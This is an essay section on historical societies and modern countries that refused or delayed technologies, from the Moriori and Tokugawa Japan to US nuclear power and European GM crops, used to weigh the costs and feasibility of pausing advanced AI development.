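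The newcomers then walked across the islands, claiming the land as they went. According to Davis and Solomon, 1,000 Moriori men met in council to decide what to do. This number is probably too high, since it would be more than half of the population. The younger men wanted to fight and argued that the Moriori outnumbered the invaders two to one. The elders replied that Nunuku's Law was a covenant with their gods, and the council kept to it. The invaders killed about 300 Moriori and enslaved the rest.

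Moriori elders later recorded 1,561 deaths between 1835 and 1863, from killing, disease and what they called *kongenge*, or despair. Only 101 Moriori were alive in 1862.

| Date | Moriori population or deaths |
|---|---|
| Peak, before European contact | About 2,000 people |
| 1835 | Roughly 1,700 to 1,800 people |
| 1835–36 | About 300 killed, or one in six |
| 1835–63 | 1,561 deaths in the elders' records |
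| 1862 | 101 people |

The 1835 figure is an inference from the others. On these numbers, about 94 percent of the population disappeared within a single lifetime.

In 1870 a land court confirmed the conquest by awarding 97.3 percent of the land to Ngāti Mutunga, although most of the invaders had gone back to Taranaki by then. The court gave the strongest rights to whoever had been in possession in 1840. The Moriori people survived, and in the 2013 census 738 people named Moriori as a tribe they belonged to. In 2020 the government agreed a settlement that included an apology and $18 million. Ngāti Mutunga's descendants on the islands disputed the historical account in New Zealand Legislation's *Moriori Claims Settlement Bill*, but the parliamentary committee judged it an accurate summary of the facts agreed between the Moriori and the Crown.

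The Moriori suffered the worst outcome of any refuser in the written record considered here, but the comparison with AI is limited because they had renounced killing, and a country that stopped developing AI would still have an army. The Moriori had not turned down a more productive way of living. They were inventive, and built rafts that stayed stable in high winds by letting the sea wash through them. Better tools would still have left them defenceless while they kept their law against killing. Nobody can know, but without that law they might have used their greater numbers to drive off the 900 recent arrivals, even with the tools they had.

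The Moriori's reputation also contributed to the attack. According to a historical account from Te Tari Whakatau, the government office that handles such settlements, the invaders came partly because they believed the Moriori would hardly resist. A sacred vow adds to the danger for a society that refuses a technology, because it makes rivals very sure that the society will not fight back.

### China and the Opium Wars

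China invented gunpowder and never renounced guns, but it gradually fell behind its rivals. When Britain attacked in 1839, at the start of the First Opium War, the Qing dynasty had ruled China since 1644, and the country had more people than all of Europe. But many Chinese soldiers still carried matchlocks, while the British had steamships and much better artillery. China had to open five ports and give up Hong Kong. In a second war, from 1856 to 1860, British and French troops took Beijing.

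Hoffman (2012), in *Why Was It Europeans Who Conquered the World?*, tries to explain why Europeans improved guns so much faster than the people who had them first. Hoffman thinks competition, historians' usual explanation, is not enough on its own. He proposes a tournament model, in which rulers spend money on war to win a prize and get better at making weapons by using them.

A simple tournament shows why it matters how evenly matched the rivals are. Let two rulers fight over a prize worth *P*, and let each one's chance of winning equal its share of their combined forces. If the weaker ruler pays *k* times as much as the stronger to raise the same force, and both choose their spending to do as well as they can, the weaker one's expected gain from fighting is

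P / (1 + k)²

This is what remains after paying for the troops but before the fixed cost of having an army or navy. If the prize is worth 100, the fixed cost is 10 and the rivals are equally efficient, *k* is 1 and each expects to gain 25. That is more than the fixed cost, so both go to war and spend heavily. If one ruler has to pay four times as much as the other, his expected gain is only 4, which is less than the fixed cost, so he stays at home. The stronger ruler then gets the prize without a fight, and neither learns anything about guns.

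Europe had several states strong enough to fight one another repeatedly. Japan also had strong rival powers until 1600, which kept its gunsmiths busy and made its armies learn quickly, but the Tokugawa victory ended this competition. The Qing conquered much of Central Asia in the eighteenth century, but after that they had no equal on their borders. China's most dangerous enemies had long been mounted nomads, against whom early guns were less useful than in a European siege. In both Japan and China, a long peace at home or the lack of an equal rival made existing weapons seem good enough.

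Hoffman's argument also implies that a freeze is easiest to keep when a serious rival is unlikely to test it, because the ruler then has little reason to improve weapons. Any challenge then comes from people who have been competing somewhere else.

China kept most of its territory and nearly all of its population, but it lost control of its tariffs, and its courts lost authority over foreigners. It began to build modern arsenals and ships in the 1860s, after the second defeat. In 1895 it lost another war, to Japan.

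### Adopting late

A society that has fallen behind can still survive if it learns of the danger early enough and gets the technology before its rivals do lasting damage.

| Society | Contact with stronger rivals | Warning | Late adoption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | Distant; a few Dutch traders | Decades of reports, then several months between two American visits | Succeeded within about 50 years |
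| Qing China | Foreign traders on the coast | Decades, but little change before the first defeat | Slow and partial |
| Waikato | Close and hostile | About a year after Hongi Hika brought his muskets home | Succeeded within about six years, after heavy losses |
| Moriori | Occasional ships, then settlers on their own land | Weeks at most | None |

Some people in Japan saw the danger long before the warships came. Galindo García notes that the scholar Aizawa Seishisai argued in 1825 that Japan could resist foreign influence only by adopting foreign weapons. In 1842, the year China lost the First Opium War, Sakuma Shōzan judged Edo's coastal defences inadequate. But the shogunate was short of money and feared that rearmed daimyo would become too strong to control. The lord Tokugawa Nariaki asked for funds to rearm but did not get them.

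Commodore Matthew Perry of the U.S. Navy arrived with four warships in July 1853, demanded that Japan open its ports, and left. He came back with a larger fleet early the next year, and the shogunate signed a treaty. Later treaties took away Japan's control of its tariffs and put foreigners beyond the reach of its courts, as similar treaties had done in China. When two powerful domains, Satsuma and Chōshū, resisted, foreign ships bombarded them in 1863 and 1864. Both then bought modern weapons from Western merchants and used them to help overthrow the shogunate in 1868.

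Japan therefore survived, though the government that had frozen its weapons fell. The new Meiji government hired foreign experts, conscripted an army and built a modern navy. It also took thousands of old matchlocks out of storage, fitted them with newer firing mechanisms and used them against rebellious samurai, according to lupusyonderboy. In 1905 Japan defeated Russia. It had missed two centuries of military development but caught up with a European great power in about fifty years, because it could buy or copy what others had developed.

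Several things made this possible. Japan had around 30 million people, skilled metalworkers and officials who could collect taxes. The foreign powers mostly wanted trade, and governing so many people from across an ocean would have cost them a great deal. They also competed with one another, so Japan could find somebody willing to sell it rifles and train its officers. Above all, nobody tried to conquer Japan during the fifteen years between Perry's arrival and the fall of the shogunate, when it was weak and divided.

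The Moriori had none of this. There were fewer than 2,000 of them, and their enemies wanted their land and were already living on it. They could have got guns only from the few ships that visited. If the younger men had won the argument in the council, the Moriori would have had to fight within days, with whatever weapons they had. The shogunate had restricted guns to keep itself in power and could drop the policy when it became dangerous, whereas the Moriori elders believed that breaking Nunuku's Law would be a worse loss for their people than losing the islands.

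## Communities that refuse technology under a state's protection

The Amish, a Christian community in North America, refuse to fight, as the Moriori did. They also refuse cars, televisions and power from the grid. Unlike the Moriori, they live in a country that defends them. Their population grew by nearly a third between 2017 and June 2026, to 421,200, according to Elizabethtown College's *Amish Population Profile 2026* (2026).

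### How an Amish church decides

An Amish church district is a congregation of 20 to 40 households with its own *Ordnung* (German for "order"), a mostly unwritten set of rules about dress, schooling, leisure and machines. Members promise at baptism to obey it, and the church can excommunicate anyone who breaks the promise. According to Elizabethtown College's *Regulations*, church leaders revise the rules when new questions come up, usually after hearing from members. Each congregation affirms its rules, including those against using certain technologies, twice a year before communion.

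The Old Order Amish forbid members to own cars, televisions, radios or personal computers, or to connect to the public electricity supply. But many use batteries, solar panels, gas grills and modern shop tools, and hire drivers from outside the community. Some keep a tractor at the barn but will not take it into the field. Elizabethtown College's *Technology* (2013) says the Amish do not think technology is evil in itself, but fear that it will speed up their assimilation into the society around them. Cars would scatter the community, and television would bring in outsiders' values. They judge a machine mainly by whether the group would survive it, rather than by how well it works.

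Ems describes one Amish settlement's response to mobile phones in *How the Amish Let Technology in Without Letting It Take Over*. About 100 construction crews left the settlement every day and needed to make calls. Many members already had cell phones, but several ministers wanted them to give these up because of pornography and private messages. The settlement's solution was the "black-box phone", a landline telephone that connects to the cellular network and runs off a vehicle's cigarette lighter. It is too bulky to carry around and cannot send texts or go online. The whole crew shares it and can hear the calls.

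The ministers hoped that nobody would then need a personal phone. But Ems kept meeting people who owned one despite their church's rule, and one minister had a smartphone and a Facebook account. Ems sees this as room to adapt, though it could also be the start of slow adoption. People can break the rule fairly often without defeating its purpose, as with the guns hidden in Japanese villages.

### Why there are more of them every year

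Amish couples have five or more children on average, and at least 85 percent of the children join the church as young adults. Very few outsiders convert. With five children per couple and 85 percent retention, each couple adds 4.25 adults to the church, so each generation is about twice the size of the last. The population would stop growing only if retention fell to about 40 percent. This calculation excludes early deaths and people who never have children. In the model that Cortell-Nicolau and colleagues applied to early farmers, an outnumbered group lasts if it can replace the people it loses through contact, and the Amish do so easily.

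Elizabethtown College says that the Amish population doubles about every 20 years. In the latest year it grew by 10,245 people, or 2.5 percent, and at that rate it would take about 28 years to double. The Amish founded 43 new settlements that year, and no existing settlement dissolved.

These figures include only groups that travel by horse and buggy, so they exclude the Beachy Amish, who drive cars, and any church that switches to cars. They show that people who keep refusing cars can multiply, but not how many churches have stopped refusing.

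### What the Amish do not have to provide

The Amish need no army because the United States has one. EBSCO's *Amish Culture* lists their exemptions from the draft, from the requirement to attend school until age 16, and from Social Security, the federal pension system. Teaching American History's *Wisconsin v. Yoder* (1972) covers the Supreme Court case behind the school exemption, in which the Court ruled on religious grounds for three fathers who would not send their children to school after the eighth grade. Justice William O. Douglas partly dissented because he thought the children should have a say. The school exemption probably helps the Amish keep their young people, since someone who left school at 14 has fewer ways to earn a living elsewhere.

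The Supreme Court has not granted the Amish every exemption they sought. In 1982 it ruled against an Amish carpenter who had refused to pay Social Security tax for his employees. The exemption Congress had written covered only the self-employed, according to a summary of the ruling on Justia, a legal website. In 1988 Congress extended the exemption to Amish employers of Amish workers.

The Amish also depend on outsiders for their income. Stuhldreher (2016) reported in *21st-century pressures raise dilemmas, shift boundaries in Amish life* that most Amish households now live on wages or a small business instead of farming. One furniture maker whom Ems met did not use the internet or email, which put his business at risk as his mostly non-Amish customers began ordering online. He now uses a service that turns emails into faxes. The Amish also rely on outside hospitals for surgery, because they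 do not go to college and so cannot train their own doctors.

The growth of the Amish is weak evidence of how a society would do under the same rules if it had to supply its own soldiers, surgeons and customers.

### Peoples who refuse contact

The Sentinelese live on North Sentinel, an Indian island about the size of Manhattan, and shoot arrows at people who try to land. Survival International's *Uncontacted Indigenous Peoples* (2025) recounts how Indian officials tried to befriend them between the 1960s and the late 1990s, sometimes by offering coconuts. In 1974 an arrow hit a filmmaker in the thigh. In 2018 the Sentinelese killed an American missionary who came back after they had warned him off. They refuse visitors more than they refuse technology. Most uncontacted peoples have metal tools, which they trade for, take from neighbours or find washed up on the shore.

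A community armed with bows and arrows can keep a modern state out only if the state agrees to stay out. India does so under *The Andaman and Nicobar Islands (Protection of Aboriginal Tribes) Regulation, 1956*, which lets officials close a tribal reserve to anyone without a pass. The maximum penalty was originally one year in prison. According to Lok Sabha's *Buffer Zone* (2012), a minister's written answer to the Indian parliament, a 2012 amendment raised this to three years for encroaching on a reserve or photographing its people, and to seven for giving them alcohol or explosives. Vajiram IAS, an Indian school for civil-service candidates, cites a 2011 census estimate of about 50 Sentinelese and says their reserve extends 5 kilometres out to sea.

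The 1956 regulation also let the islands' chief official redraw a reserve's boundaries, or give land inside it to outsiders "in the public interest". In 1957 the government put Great Nicobar on the same list of reserves as North Sentinel. It now plans to build a large industrial port on Great Nicobar, which is home to the Shompen, most of whom reject contact. Survival International thinks the project could wipe them out. Mongabay's *India's isolated island tribes need autonomy to survive rising threats, says scholar* (2026) reports that Manish Chandi, a researcher who has worked with the islands' tribes for decades, also sees large projects as a threat to them, along with illegal fishing and misinformed welfare policies.

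Survival International counts at least 196 uncontacted peoples or groups in ten countries, 124 of them in Brazil. Its estimate in 2000 was at least 70, but the increase mostly reflects better evidence. Logging threatens nearly 65 percent of the groups, mining more than 40 percent and agribusiness more than 20 percent. Disease typically kills over 80 percent of a newly contacted people in the Brazilian Amazon. Survival warns that nearly half of the groups could disappear within ten years if nobody stops the activities threatening them. Survival is a campaigning organisation, and Mongabay's *Report urges full protection of world's 196 uncontacted Indigenous peoples* (2025) quotes a specialist who did not endorse all of Survival's claims.

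Protection for isolated peoples varies widely within Brazil. In June and July 2026, government agents spent 60 days marking the borders of a 411,000-hectare territory for the Kawahiva, an isolated people who had waited decades for it, according to Mongabay's *Brazil marks borders for isolated Indigenous group in the Amazon after decades* (2026). But 36 of Brazil's uncontacted groups live on land with no protected status. Survival International also reports that while Jair Bolsonaro was president, officials conspired to suppress evidence of uncontacted people in one territory so that ranchers could use the land.

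### Foragers without a protector

The Chabu are hunter-gatherers in the forests of southwestern Ethiopia who are now starting to farm. Farmers and herders began moving into their region 1,500 to 2,000 years ago, according to UC Davis' *How the Transition to Agriculture Affects Populations in the Present Day*. *Hunter-gatherer genomes reveal diverse demographic trajectories during the rise of farming* (Gopalan, Berl and colleagues, 2022) analysed DNA from 83 Chabu and 192 of their neighbours to find out how their numbers had changed since then.

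The method relies on long stretches of DNA that two people share because they inherited them from the same ancestor. In a small population, people are more likely to have recent ancestors in common, so they share more of these stretches. Each generation breaks the stretches up, so their length indicates how long ago the ancestor lived. Gopalan and colleagues used the number and length of these stretches to estimate the effective population, a measure of breeding numbers, from 60 to four generations ago.

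| Group | Way of life today | Change in effective population |
|---|---|---|
| Chabu | Foraging, turning to farming | From about 6,000 to 200 |
| Hadza (Tanzania) | Foraging | From about 3,500 to 160 |
| Majang | Small-scale farming | Down about 85 percent from 5,000 |
| Gumuz | Small-scale farming | Nearly doubled from 3,500 |

The effective population of the Chabu fell by about 97 percent, but the number of people probably fell by less. There are 1,700 to 2,500 Chabu today, far more than the effective population of 200. If their ancestors married into other forager groups until farmers cut them off from those groups, the effective population would have shrunk even without many deaths. Gopalan and colleagues think the spread of farming did break up such marriage networks.

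The Chabu are thought to have lost land for centuries, and they certainly have in the past two decades. They have no recognised claim to their forests, and development projects and farmers short of land have taken much of this land. More Chabu men now prefer to marry women from neighbouring peoples, so the Chabu are also being absorbed into those peoples.

Taking up farming did not always keep a group from shrinking. The Majang and the Gumuz are genetically very similar, and both now farm, but one group shrank while the other grew. Gopalan and colleagues suggest that the Majang may have started farming later. Forager groups have also declined in Asia, where a study cited in *Hunter–gatherer genetics research* found that 27 of 34 groups had shrunk after farming came to their region.

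### Why some foragers lasted

In 1500 CE hunter-gatherers were about 1 percent of the world's people but still occupied a third of its land. By 2000 they were 0.001 percent of the world's people. In *The Persistence of Hunting and Gathering Economies*, Svizzero and Tisdell (2015) ask why any were left. Some lived on land that was poor for crops, and others mixed a little farming with a lot of foraging. Both explanations also fit the prehistoric holdouts of northern Europe. Some foragers also wanted no more than they had. One !Kung man in southern Africa asked an anthropologist why his people should plant "when there are so many mongongo nuts in the world".

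Trade could help foragers keep foraging or slowly draw them into farming. The Mlabri, about 300 people in Thailand and Laos, seem to descend from farmers but have lived by foraging for some 600 years, trading with settled neighbours. But Svizzero argues that in Stone Age Denmark, what foragers sold gradually lost value relative to the food they bought from farmers, until most foragers had to farm.

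Contact can also change what people want. Svizzero and Tisdell describe an experiment in which Hadza living near markets were much more reluctant to trade away something they owned than Hadza living in isolation. If dealing with adopters makes refusers think more like adopters, the Amish have good reason to worry about television, and there is reason to expect refusal to weaken over generations even when nobody attacks.

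Svizzero and Tisdell expect some foraging societies to survive if they get rights to their land. The Amish have land rights that the Chabu lack, which may partly explain why the two groups have fared differently, although they also differ in almost every other way.

### Can a country live like the Amish?

The Amish show that a group that refuses a technology can grow alongside better-armed neighbors who adopt it, if those neighbors choose to protect the group. The Amish run their own churches and schools, but they obey American law and have no separate say over war and peace. A country with only that much independence would have lost its self-rule, so it would not be stable in the full sense.

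No world government protects countries, but they can have allies. Iceland has no standing army and relies on the other members of NATO for defense. A small country could likewise give up advanced AI and rely on an ally that kept it. Not every country can do this, because some country has to keep the AI. The United States could not easily do it either, since it has no stronger ally. If it alone stopped developing AI, it would have to rely on its nuclear weapons and the AI it already had.

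Anyone who lives under protection depends on the protector's continued goodwill. The Shompen may soon lose that goodwill, and the security assurances Ukraine received in 1994 did not prevent an invasion. A reasonable but limited reply is that many small states already live this way and are no less independent in daily life. Governments knowingly accept the risk of dependence, and adopting a technology does not always remove it, because a small country with its own AI might still need a powerful ally.

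The Amish have a safer kind of protection than most small states. They can vote, and they can take the government to court and win, as they did in *Yoder*, while a country has no such court to turn to when an ally breaks a promise. The United States also gives up little by protecting them, since only about one American in 800 is Amish. If they kept doubling every 20 years, there would be more than 13 million of them in a century, and Congress might be less willing to excuse them all from the draft.

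An ally's goodwill also has to last as long as the refusal does. NATO has covered Iceland since 1949, so protection could outlast a ten-year pause, but a country that gave up AI for good would need every future government of its protector to agree to defend it.

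## Surveys of modern civilian technologies that were delayed or refused

Modern countries have turned down many civilian technologies without losing their independence, and several researchers have collected such cases to see whether people could hold back AI as well. Italy, for example, had shut down all four of its nuclear power plants by 1990 and has not opened one since. *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023), a case study from AI Impacts, a research group that works on the future of AI, cites a 2008 Italian government estimate that put the cost at more than €50 billion. But Italy kept its land and its self-rule, and it could buy nuclear electricity from its neighbours.

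### What the surveys count

Matthijs Maas, who studies AI governance, has compiled a list of about 160 possible cases of technological restraint. Maas rates how strong the restraint was in each case and how well the case applies to advanced AI, but calls these ratings subjective and says many of the cases need much more analysis. *Paths Untaken* (2022), Maas's essay on the legal site Verfassungsblog, defines restraint as a decision to hold off indefinitely on developing a technology, or at least on deploying it.

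Several of the essay's examples don't meet this definition. People wove cloth for about five thousand years before the flying shuttle appeared in 1733, apparently because nobody had thought of it. English investors neglected mechanised sawmills for centuries because they wrongly believed that Parliament had outlawed them. The essay also lists a 250-year ban on firearms in Tokugawa Japan, but villagers there kept their guns. Other examples fit better. The Soviet Union cancelled an early version of the internet, risk and cost ended work on nuclear-powered aircraft, and in the early 1990s the American defence research agency DARPA dropped a ten-year programme to build thinking machines.

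Maas finds many causes of restraint, from bureaucratic infighting to public pressure, and concludes that it has been more common than people at the time often expected. But in 2022 Maas thought that AI would be harder to restrain than most of these technologies. Stopping a technology was easier when it needed years of work before it earned anything, a single institution controlled it, or the public disliked it. Maas judged that AI had these features weakly or not at all.

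AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* uses a narrower definition. It looks for cases where somebody could have expected to gain a lot from a technology but held back because of harms that would not directly affect them. The group found candidates by brainstorming, asking around and reading, and then picked promising ones, so it was looking for successes. It has investigated three, and AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* gives rough estimates of what the refusers gave up:

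- Geoengineering, which would cool the planet, for instance by reflecting sunlight: $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year by mid-century.
- Nuclear power, in some countries: $1 billion to $10 billion and 1,000 to 10,000 lives a year.
- Trials that deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine: $1 trillion to $10 trillion and 100,000 to a million lives during the COVID-19 pandemic.

In AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?*, Rick Korzekwa attributes the restraint mainly to social norms, the influence of small groups of scientists, and the incentives of regulators, who get blamed for approving something harmful but get little credit for approving something useful. Korzekwa's biggest doubt is whether anyone could have collected these gains. Cleaner air benefits everyone, not just the company that builds a reactor, and a vaccine maker might have earned little extra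 by finishing two months sooner. The gain that anyone passed up might therefore have been closer to $10 billion than to $1 trillion. AI companies expect to keep much of the value they create, which makes them harder to hold back.

Another comparison estimates by how many percentage points protests raised the chance of such outcomes. Its author, who has taken part in AI protests, looked for technologies with commercial or strategic pressures like those behind AI and spent a few hours on each case.

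| Outcome | Estimated effect of protests (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Stronger British climate policies, 2019 | 40–70 |
| Cancellation of SCoPEx, a Harvard geoengineering experiment | 30–60 |
| Europe's halt to new genetically modified crops, late 1990s | 30–50 |
| Germany's nuclear phase-out, 2011–2023 | 10–30 |
| National bans on CFCs, which damage the ozone layer, late 1970s | 5–25 |
| Stricter international rules on CFCs from 1990 | 1–10 |

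For example, an effect of 40 points would mean that the protests raised Europe's chance of halting new crops from 50 to 90 percent. The estimates are one person's guesses after brief research, and their ranges probably understate the uncertainty. The table includes only successful protests, so it cannot show how often protests fail.

*Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* (Vermeer, 2024), a report for the think tank RAND, examines nuclear technology, the internet, encryption and genetic engineering. Vermeer chose these technologies because influential people already wanted to copy their rules for AI, and because they differ from one another. The report is about governance in general, so it includes the internet, which the US government funded and then largely left to others to run. Its judgments are qualitative, and it doesn't estimate how often restraint works.

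In one of Vermeer's cases, biologists learned to combine DNA from different organisms in the early 1970s, worried that the results might cause cancer, and voluntarily stopped certain experiments worldwide. In 1975 about 140 people, including a Soviet delegation, met at Asilomar in California and agreed to resume the experiments under restrictions. The pause held, but it was short, and the community was small and agreed that the risks were real. Vermeer thinks an AI moratorium is unlikely to succeed without similar agreement, and notes that even many signatories of the 2023 call for a six-month pause ignored it.

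For about two decades, the US government restricted exports of strong encryption to stop it from spreading. The controls very likely limited its spread, but determined users got it anyway. Some evidence suggests that American software companies also lost market share to foreign firms that faced no such restrictions. The government dismantled most of the controls within a few years of a 1996 National Academies report that criticized them. The United States never stopped using encryption itself, but the case shows that a country acting alone can help foreign competitors and still fail to keep a technology from the users it worries about most.

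### Nuclear power in the United States

In 1973 the US Atomic Energy Commission forecast that nuclear power would supply 55.8 percent of the country's electricity by 2000. Its share has been about 20 percent since the late 1980s. No American reactor begun between 1979 and 2012 was completed. In 2013 work started on two reactors at the Vogtle plant in Georgia, and both were later finished.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) kept tightening its safety rules, sometimes while a plant was already under construction, though no national law forbade new reactors. According to AI Impacts, reactors begun in the late 1970s took 2.4 times as long to build as those begun in the 1960s and cost nine times as much. The group is unsure whether anti-nuclear activists intended these delays and costs or whether the NRC had no reason to care if anyone built reactors.

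Others doubt that safety fears were the main cause. AIER (2026), a free-market research institute, describes commercial nuclear power as having delivered less than it promised, and blames technological complexity as well as government policy. Demand for electricity also grew more slowly than planners had expected. Poberejsky and Gex (2024), in *The effect of TMI on the electric grid*, give more weight to the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island, Pennsylvania, in 1979. They accept that about 40 percent of reactor cancellations came before the accident, but only three of those reactors were under construction, whereas utilities abandoned 32 partly built reactors between 1980 and 1984.

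So the halt was partly a refusal and partly a business failure, and nobody decided on it as a whole. It is still a useful test of what happens to a large country that stops expanding a major technology while others keep expanding it.

AI Impacts estimated the annual cost by supposing that a fifth of American electricity came from new nuclear plants instead of coal. The country generates about 4 billion megawatt-hours a year, so a fifth is 800 million. If looser rules made nuclear power $20 per megawatt-hour cheaper than coal, the saving would be

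800 million × $20 = $16 billion a year

This is about 4 percent of what Americans spend on electricity, and less than 0.1 percent of the US economy. The switch would also prevent up to 20,000 deaths a year from air pollution. If the new plants replaced natural gas, they would save little money and prevent about 2,000 deaths a year.

Poberejsky and Gex estimate far higher numbers. They used data from other countries to model an America without the accident, and concluded that it would have about 200 more reactors today. They also argue that the accident held back research, and that reactors would otherwise have become about three times as powerful. On these assumptions, nuclear plants could supply 94 percent of the grid, and the switch to nuclear power would have prevented about 2.3 million premature deaths between 1979 and 2020. These figures are best read as an upper limit, because the United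 States has much more coal and gas than France or Japan and so had less reason to build reactors.

Even a loss on that scale did not make the United States weaker than its rivals. The Soviet Union kept building reactors after 1979 and collapsed in 1991. The United States kept its existing plants, nuclear weapons and nuclear submarines, and it had good substitutes for new reactors. Pielke's *Can America Build Nuclear Again?* shows that the United States has more than tripled the electricity it generates from natural gas since 2000, while its nuclear generation has stayed flat.

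The United States lost much of its lead in reactors. According to van Dyke's *AI Will Force a Nuclear Reckoning*, China had almost no commercial nuclear power in 1990. In 2021 a Chinese plant began producing power with a gas-cooled reactor based on a German one that ran from 1967 to 1988. AI Impacts' *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia* points out that China also has an experimental molten salt reactor modelled on one that Americans operated in the 1960s. China was able to reuse old designs, but it took decades to do so. Meanwhile, research seems to have slowed around the world, so the technology the leaders had when they stopped remained close to the frontier for a long time.

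AI Impacts cites an estimate that closing about half of Germany's nuclear reactors raised operating costs by $1.6 billion a year and caused 1,100 extra deaths a year from air pollution. Germany also relied heavily on Russian gas, and when much of that supply stopped after Russia invaded Ukraine, it burned more coal in place of the lost nuclear power. It still closed its last reactors in April 2023. Reactors would not have replaced all the gas, since much of it heats buildings, but giving up a technology can leave a country more dependent on whoever sells the substitute.

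### The return to reactors

American demand for electricity was flat for most of the 2000s and 2010s but is now rising sharply, mainly because of data centres for AI and other computing, according to Energy Analytics' *Financing the Nuclear Future*. In May 2025 the White House ordered a reform of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). In 2026, after a 14-month review, the NRC approved the country's first small modular reactor, at Clinch River in Tennessee, granting the Tennessee Valley Authority a construction permit (NRC, 2026). In November it issued a permit for four reactors at a Dow chemical site in Texas, the first American permit for a high-temperature gas-cooled reactor in nearly 60 years, according to World Nuclear News' *US issues landmark construction permit for Texas SMR plant* (2026).

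Permits do not guarantee that reactors will be built. August (2026) reports in *Reactor Permits Pile Up Under Trump* that Dow has not yet decided to build. AI Now Institute's *Fission for Algorithms* (2025) warns that the push to power AI with nuclear energy could lead regulators to accept more radiation risk.

Restarting is slow partly because the builders and suppliers have gone. AEI's *America’s AI Future Rests on Nuclear Power* reports that the first of two new reactors at Vogtle ran late and over budget, while the second cost much less because the workers had learned from the first. In *Technically Lost*, an essay on the blog criticalmaas, Maas suggests that the skills to make a complex product can fade in little more than a decade once production stops. When NASA wanted to revive its Apollo-era moon rocket engine in 2013, it still had the blueprints but had to redesign almost the whole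 engine. A ten-year pause in AI could similarly erode a country's skills, although the loss would be smaller if the country kept running and repairing its existing systems.

### Genetically modified crops in Europe

Between 1996 and 1999, European opinion turned sharply against genetically modified (GM) crops. The cloning of Dolly the sheep and the outbreak of mad cow disease contributed, though neither involved GM crops. Environmental groups, farmers, consumer organisations and religious groups campaigned against what they saw as an injustice by companies such as Monsanto. By 1999 European governments had stopped approving new GM crops, and they did not resume until 2004.

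Campaigners against GM crops won even though Monsanto spent $5 million on a single European advertising campaign and biotech companies spent more than $140 million on lobbying in the United States between 1998 and 2003. They also won without GM crops having caused any disaster. This is encouraging for people who want to restrain AI before it does great harm, but it also suggests that public pressure may not track the actual risks.

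After 2004 the European Union approved many GM products for import, but its farmers still grow only one GM crop, an insect-resistant maize. They plant it on about 100,000 hectares, compared with more than 70 million hectares of GM crops in the United States. The refusal to grow GM crops has lasted for more than a quarter of a century.

The loss of output is uncertain. Studies around the world suggest that GM crops raise yields by about a fifth on average, with larger gains in poor countries, where farmers have fewer other ways to control pests. Agriculture makes up less than 2 percent of the EU's economy. Even if GM seeds raised all European farm output by a fifth, which is surely an overestimate, the economy would see a one-time gain of less than 0.4 percent.

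Rivals gained markets from Europe's choice but little power over Europe. The United States, Canada and Argentina challenged the halt at the World Trade Organization, which ruled in 2006 that the EU had caused undue delays, but the ruling did not make European farmers plant GM crops. Europeans still benefit from the crops they refused to grow, because their livestock eat large amounts of imported GM soy, much as the Amish refuse to own cars but hire drivers. Europe therefore depends on foreign soy, but several countries compete to sell it.

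Gene editing, a newer technique that can change a plant's own DNA without adding genes from another species, has weakened Europe's refusal. In December 2025, negotiators for the EU's governments and Parliament agreed to exempt plants from most of the rules for GM crops if their edits are limited and conventional breeding could also produce them. The stricter rules would still cover other edited plants, including those made to tolerate herbicides. Supporters wanted hardier crops and feared that European plant breeders would fall behind foreign competitors. This adoption is late and partial, and Europe could take its time because lagging in crop technology did not expose it to conquest.

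### Would pausing AI be like pausing electricity?

Opponents of a pause can reasonably object that none of these technologies mattered enough to be compared with AI. Americans burned gas instead of building new reactors, and Europeans grew conventional crops instead of GM ones. AI that could do most human work would have no such substitute, and in simple growth models it makes economies grow about ten times as fast. It would then drive most innovation and most improvements in living standards. On this view, pausing AI now would be like pausing electricity in 1880, which would have held back most other technologies.

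Suppose a refuser and an adopter start with equal economies, and the refuser's grows by 2 percent a year while the adopter's grows by 20 percent. The adopter's economy would be 38 percent larger after two years, more than twice as large after five, and about five times as large after ten. By comparison, the United States may have lost $16 billion a year by not building reactors, a loss it would hardly notice.

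Nobody knows whether growth of 20 percent a year is possible, or how soon it could begin. The refuser might grow faster than 2 percent, because it could keep finding uses for the AI it already had. If it grew 5 percent a year, the adopter's economy would be 3.8 times as large after ten years instead of five times. But a pause that worked by limiting the chip supply would probably slow some of those uses, such as training robots.

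The comparison with giving up electricity in 1880 is a stronger objection to relinquishing AI permanently than to pausing it briefly. Electricity took decades to transform the economy, and in 1900 electric motors still supplied only about 5 percent of the mechanical power in American factories. A country that had paused electricity from 1880 to 1890 would have missed very little, but a pause until 1930 would have put it in serious trouble. The comparison counts against a short pause only if AI brings economic benefits much faster than electricity did. That may well be the case, since companies can distribute software far more quickly than they can rewire factories.

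AI Impacts replies that progress can stop in one industry while the rest of society carries on. *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia* gives the example of nuclear power in the United States, which built almost no new plants for 45 years after 1978 because regulation made reactors uneconomic. Other industries kept growing, though someone told of the halt in advance might have expected a nuclear war, an economic collapse or a police state. AI Impacts expects that a long halt to AI could be similarly uneventful. It also argues that research does not simply move abroad when one country restricts it, because innovation depends on a few places with the right people, money and laws. Only a few companies can make the most advanced chips, which should also make AI easier to regulate.

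This is a good answer to people who think that only a world police state could stop AI, or that society would collapse without it, but a weaker answer to the worry about rivals. The United States could manage without new reactors because other countries' reactors didn't threaten it, but it might not cope beside a country whose economy was five times as large. AI research also already has strong centres in both the United States and China, so a halt in one country would leave the other with the people, money and laws that innovation needs.

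AI Impacts acknowledges other differences. People can do AI research remotely and send a finished system anywhere, and simple economic models suggest that powerful AI would greatly benefit whoever adopted it. Most of the pauses lasted only about 50 years, so they offer little guidance about a permanent ban. A reader's comment on *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia* adds that a company can train and deploy an AI system within a year and perhaps break even a few years later, whereas reactors take much longer to pay off, so politicians had less to lose by restricting them.

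Korzekwa also points out that the risks of most past technologies grew with the amount that people built. A ban that stopped 95 percent of reactors, for example, would have prevented roughly 95 percent of the nuclear waste. If a single powerful AI system could endanger everyone, a ban that worked as well as the restrictions on nuclear power would still fail.

### Why a success rate means little

We cannot work out how often restraint succeeds from Maas's list of 160 candidates, because it includes technologies that people held back but not every technology they tried to hold back. Suppose that 100 of the candidates turn out to be real refusals. The success rate would be 50 percent if people had seriously tried to stop 200 technologies, but only 5 percent if they had tried to stop 2,000.

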